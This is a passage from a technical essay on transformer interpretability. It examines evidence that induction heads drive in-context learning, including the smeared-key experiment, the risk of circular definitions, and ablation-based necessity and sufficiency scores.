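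#### The smeared-key experiment

The best reply is the experiment in which Olsson and colleagues let each head blend neighbouring keys, because it could have failed. The new key at position *j* is

$$k_j^{\text{new}} = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\alpha$ separately for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. Training can effectively turn off the change for a head by keeping this number close to 1.

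In "tin oak fig rye oak", suppose $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.1 and a full match scores 6. The key at "fig" is nine tenths "oak", so it scores 5.4 against the query from the final "oak". The keys at the two "oak" positions are each one tenth "oak" and score 0.6, and the others score 0. The softmax therefore gives "fig" about 98% of the attention without a previous-token head.

If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the sudden improvement in in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack. Deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If induction is only one of several major mechanisms, Olsson and colleagues expected part of the improvement to come early and the rest at the usual time. The results matched the first prediction, for both one-layer and two-layer models. (The paper's summary mentions "two-layer and larger models", but its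 account of the models lists only one- and two-layer versions.)

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that ablating a head in a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that stage. It doesn't show that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. This experiment provides evidence for that stronger claim, because in-context learning arrives sooner when induction is made easier to learn.

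The result mainly supports the copying version of the claim, and only in small models. A smeared key also lets a head attend to particular two-token phrases, which isn't induction but might explain some of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms.

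The experiment gives the circuit version no direct support. The one-layer model had no earlier head, so it had no two-step circuit, yet its in-context learning still improved. The improvement apparently depended on the ability to match on the preceding token, however the model achieved it. The experiment also barely tested the fuzzy version. Heads in a one-layer model read the token embeddings before any other layer has processed them, so they can't match on anything very abstract. If the experiment had failed, a defender could have said that fuzzy induction needs more layers.

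### When the narrow claim is true by definition

If induction heads are defined by copying, and the measure of in-context learning mostly detects copying, then the claim that induction heads do most in-context learning is true almost by definition.

Olsson and colleagues come close to this when they offer "a purely logical argument" that induction heads should contribute to in-context learning. An induction head uses earlier text as examples, and it has more of them as the text gets longer. The head should therefore improve predictions more at late positions than at early ones, and Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as better prediction at late positions. They say the argument shows only that the heads contribute something, not what fraction. That fraction depends on how much of the late advantage comes from repetition, which depends partly on the texts.

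Suppose that 30% of tokens complete a pair that has already appeared. Suppose also that a model's loss on these tokens is 1.1 nats lower at late positions than at early ones, and only 0.1 nats lower on all other tokens. The token-loss difference is

$$0.3 \times 1.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

Repeated pairs account for 0.33 of this, or just over 80%. If induction heads do all the copying and nothing else, they do most of the in-context learning by this measure. Leaving out the repeated pairs lowers the measure to 0.1, and the same heads then contribute nothing to it.

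The numbers above are invented, but Şahin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they kept only texts where copying couldn't help, the sudden rise in the token-loss difference disappeared. Olsson and colleagues had also noticed, in the paragraph from *Harry Potter*, that most of the changes in prediction during the rise involved repeated tokens. They took this as a sign that induction heads were responsible, but it is also a sign that the measure is sensitive to copying, which these heads do by definition.

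The narrow claim isn't completely circular. One-layer models don't show the rise, even though they contain heads that copy. Topic and style could also have accounted for most of the late advantage. But Olsson and colleagues use "in-context learning" for "all the ways" a model adapts to its context, which is much broader than what the score measures. Barez and colleagues present the score as a way to isolate the benefit a model gets from additional context. It does isolate that benefit for context after the 50th token, but it doesn't show what kind of benefit it is.

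These two faults can make each other harder to notice. Someone could support the word "most" with sound evidence about literal copying, using a measure that favours literal copying, and then extend the conclusion to fuzzy induction and in-context learning in general, where it could be false.

### Ways to make the claim testable

Of the available remedies, only fixing the similarity measure before looking at a head's attention makes the fuzzy version falsifiable. Researchers might take the representations at a named layer and predict that a head will attend most where those representations are closest. They would also have to specify what the head should output.

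A mixed prompt such as "France: Paris, hot: cold, Japan:" would then be a fair test. On a reasonable measure of similarity, "Japan" is closer to "France" than to "hot", so a head that matches by meaning should attend more to "Paris" than to "cold". A head that attends to whatever follows a colon would attend to both about equally. Crosbie and Shutova have already used part of this approach by choosing their categories in advance, as have Şahin and colleagues by setting a rule for similar embeddings.

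A failed prediction refutes only the chosen measure, because a head may compare contexts by features that no one thought to include. Still, if the prediction failed for representations from every layer, that would be strong evidence against the fuzzy version.

An easier option is to give each group of heads its own name. Terms such as "concept induction head" and "FV head" let researchers measure each group's contribution without crediting it to the others. But separate names don't settle how to classify a head that belongs to two groups, and the word "induction" is easily reused in new names, as in "symbolic induction head". The names may also not match the real divisions between heads.

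One way to check this is to group heads without defining any types first. Barez and colleagues describe a method that estimates how complex each head's weights are, meaning how sharply the loss responds when those weights change, and tracks the estimate through training. In a two-layer attention-only model, heads of the same type had similar curves. The method also revealed a previously unknown circuit for common token sequences, including ones interrupted by other words. It takes a lot of computation, and researchers have so far demonstrated it only on toy models.

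Tests on ordinary text would make membership depend on what heads do in normal use. They also bring back the "keep calm" problem that random tokens were meant to solve. Controlled changes to real passages could help. Barez and colleagues propose a score for how consistent a component's effect remains when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the effect across paraphrases}}{\text{mean of the squared effect}}$$

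They intend it as a check on how stable explanations are, and average it over many inputs, but it could also separate literal from fuzzy matching. Suppose researchers write four versions of the earlier half of a pattern, one of which keeps the original words. A head that matches meanings might have an effect of 2 with every version and score 1, while a head that needs exact repetition might have an effect of 2 with the original words and 0 with the other versions, and score 0.25.

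Causal scores deal with the word "most". Barez and colleagues define the necessity of a group of components as the share of performance lost when researchers ablate it. Sufficiency is the share that remains when they ablate everything else:

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without group}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{group only}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

If removing the induction heads lowers the token-loss difference from 0.40 to 0.10, their necessity is 0.75, which seems to count as "most". But induction heads need previous-token heads, so removing the previous-token heads could cause the same fall and give them a necessity of 0.75 too. Because these numbers aren't shares of a whole, two separate groups can each be responsible for "most" of the same ability. If two groups can replace each other, both may have a necessity of zero and a sufficiency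 of one. Necessity can also be negative. When Olsson and colleagues removed most of the heads that were not induction heads, the token-loss difference went up, apparently because the damaged models relied more on context for tokens they could otherwise have predicted without it.

Researchers who make a claim about the majority of in-context learning should therefore state which score they use and compare the result with that of an equally large group of other heads. Barez and colleagues recommend such comparisons, along with a specificity score that compares the effect on the target behaviour with effects on other behaviours. But none of these scores can determine which heads are induction heads. If researchers define induction heads as the heads with the largest effect on in-context learning, the claim is again true by definition.

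### How a 2026 survey words the claim

Barez and colleagues make a more cautious claim than the broad thesis. They write that "induction heads causally support in-context learning in the attention-only model", which omits "most" and specifies the kind of model that the ablations covered. An experiment could have refuted this claim, and the evidence for it is strong.

They say that the mechanism of induction becomes more complex in larger models but "the core principle remains the same": context moves across layers, and the model uses it to retrieve tokens "based on repeated subsequence matches". Moving context across layers describes almost anything a transformer does with earlier text, so the claim gets its content from the repeated subsequences, which imply literal induction or something close to it. Read this way, the sentence explains how large models continue repeated text. It doesn't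 state that they answer "Tokyo" by the same principle, or that induction accounts for most of what they learn from context.
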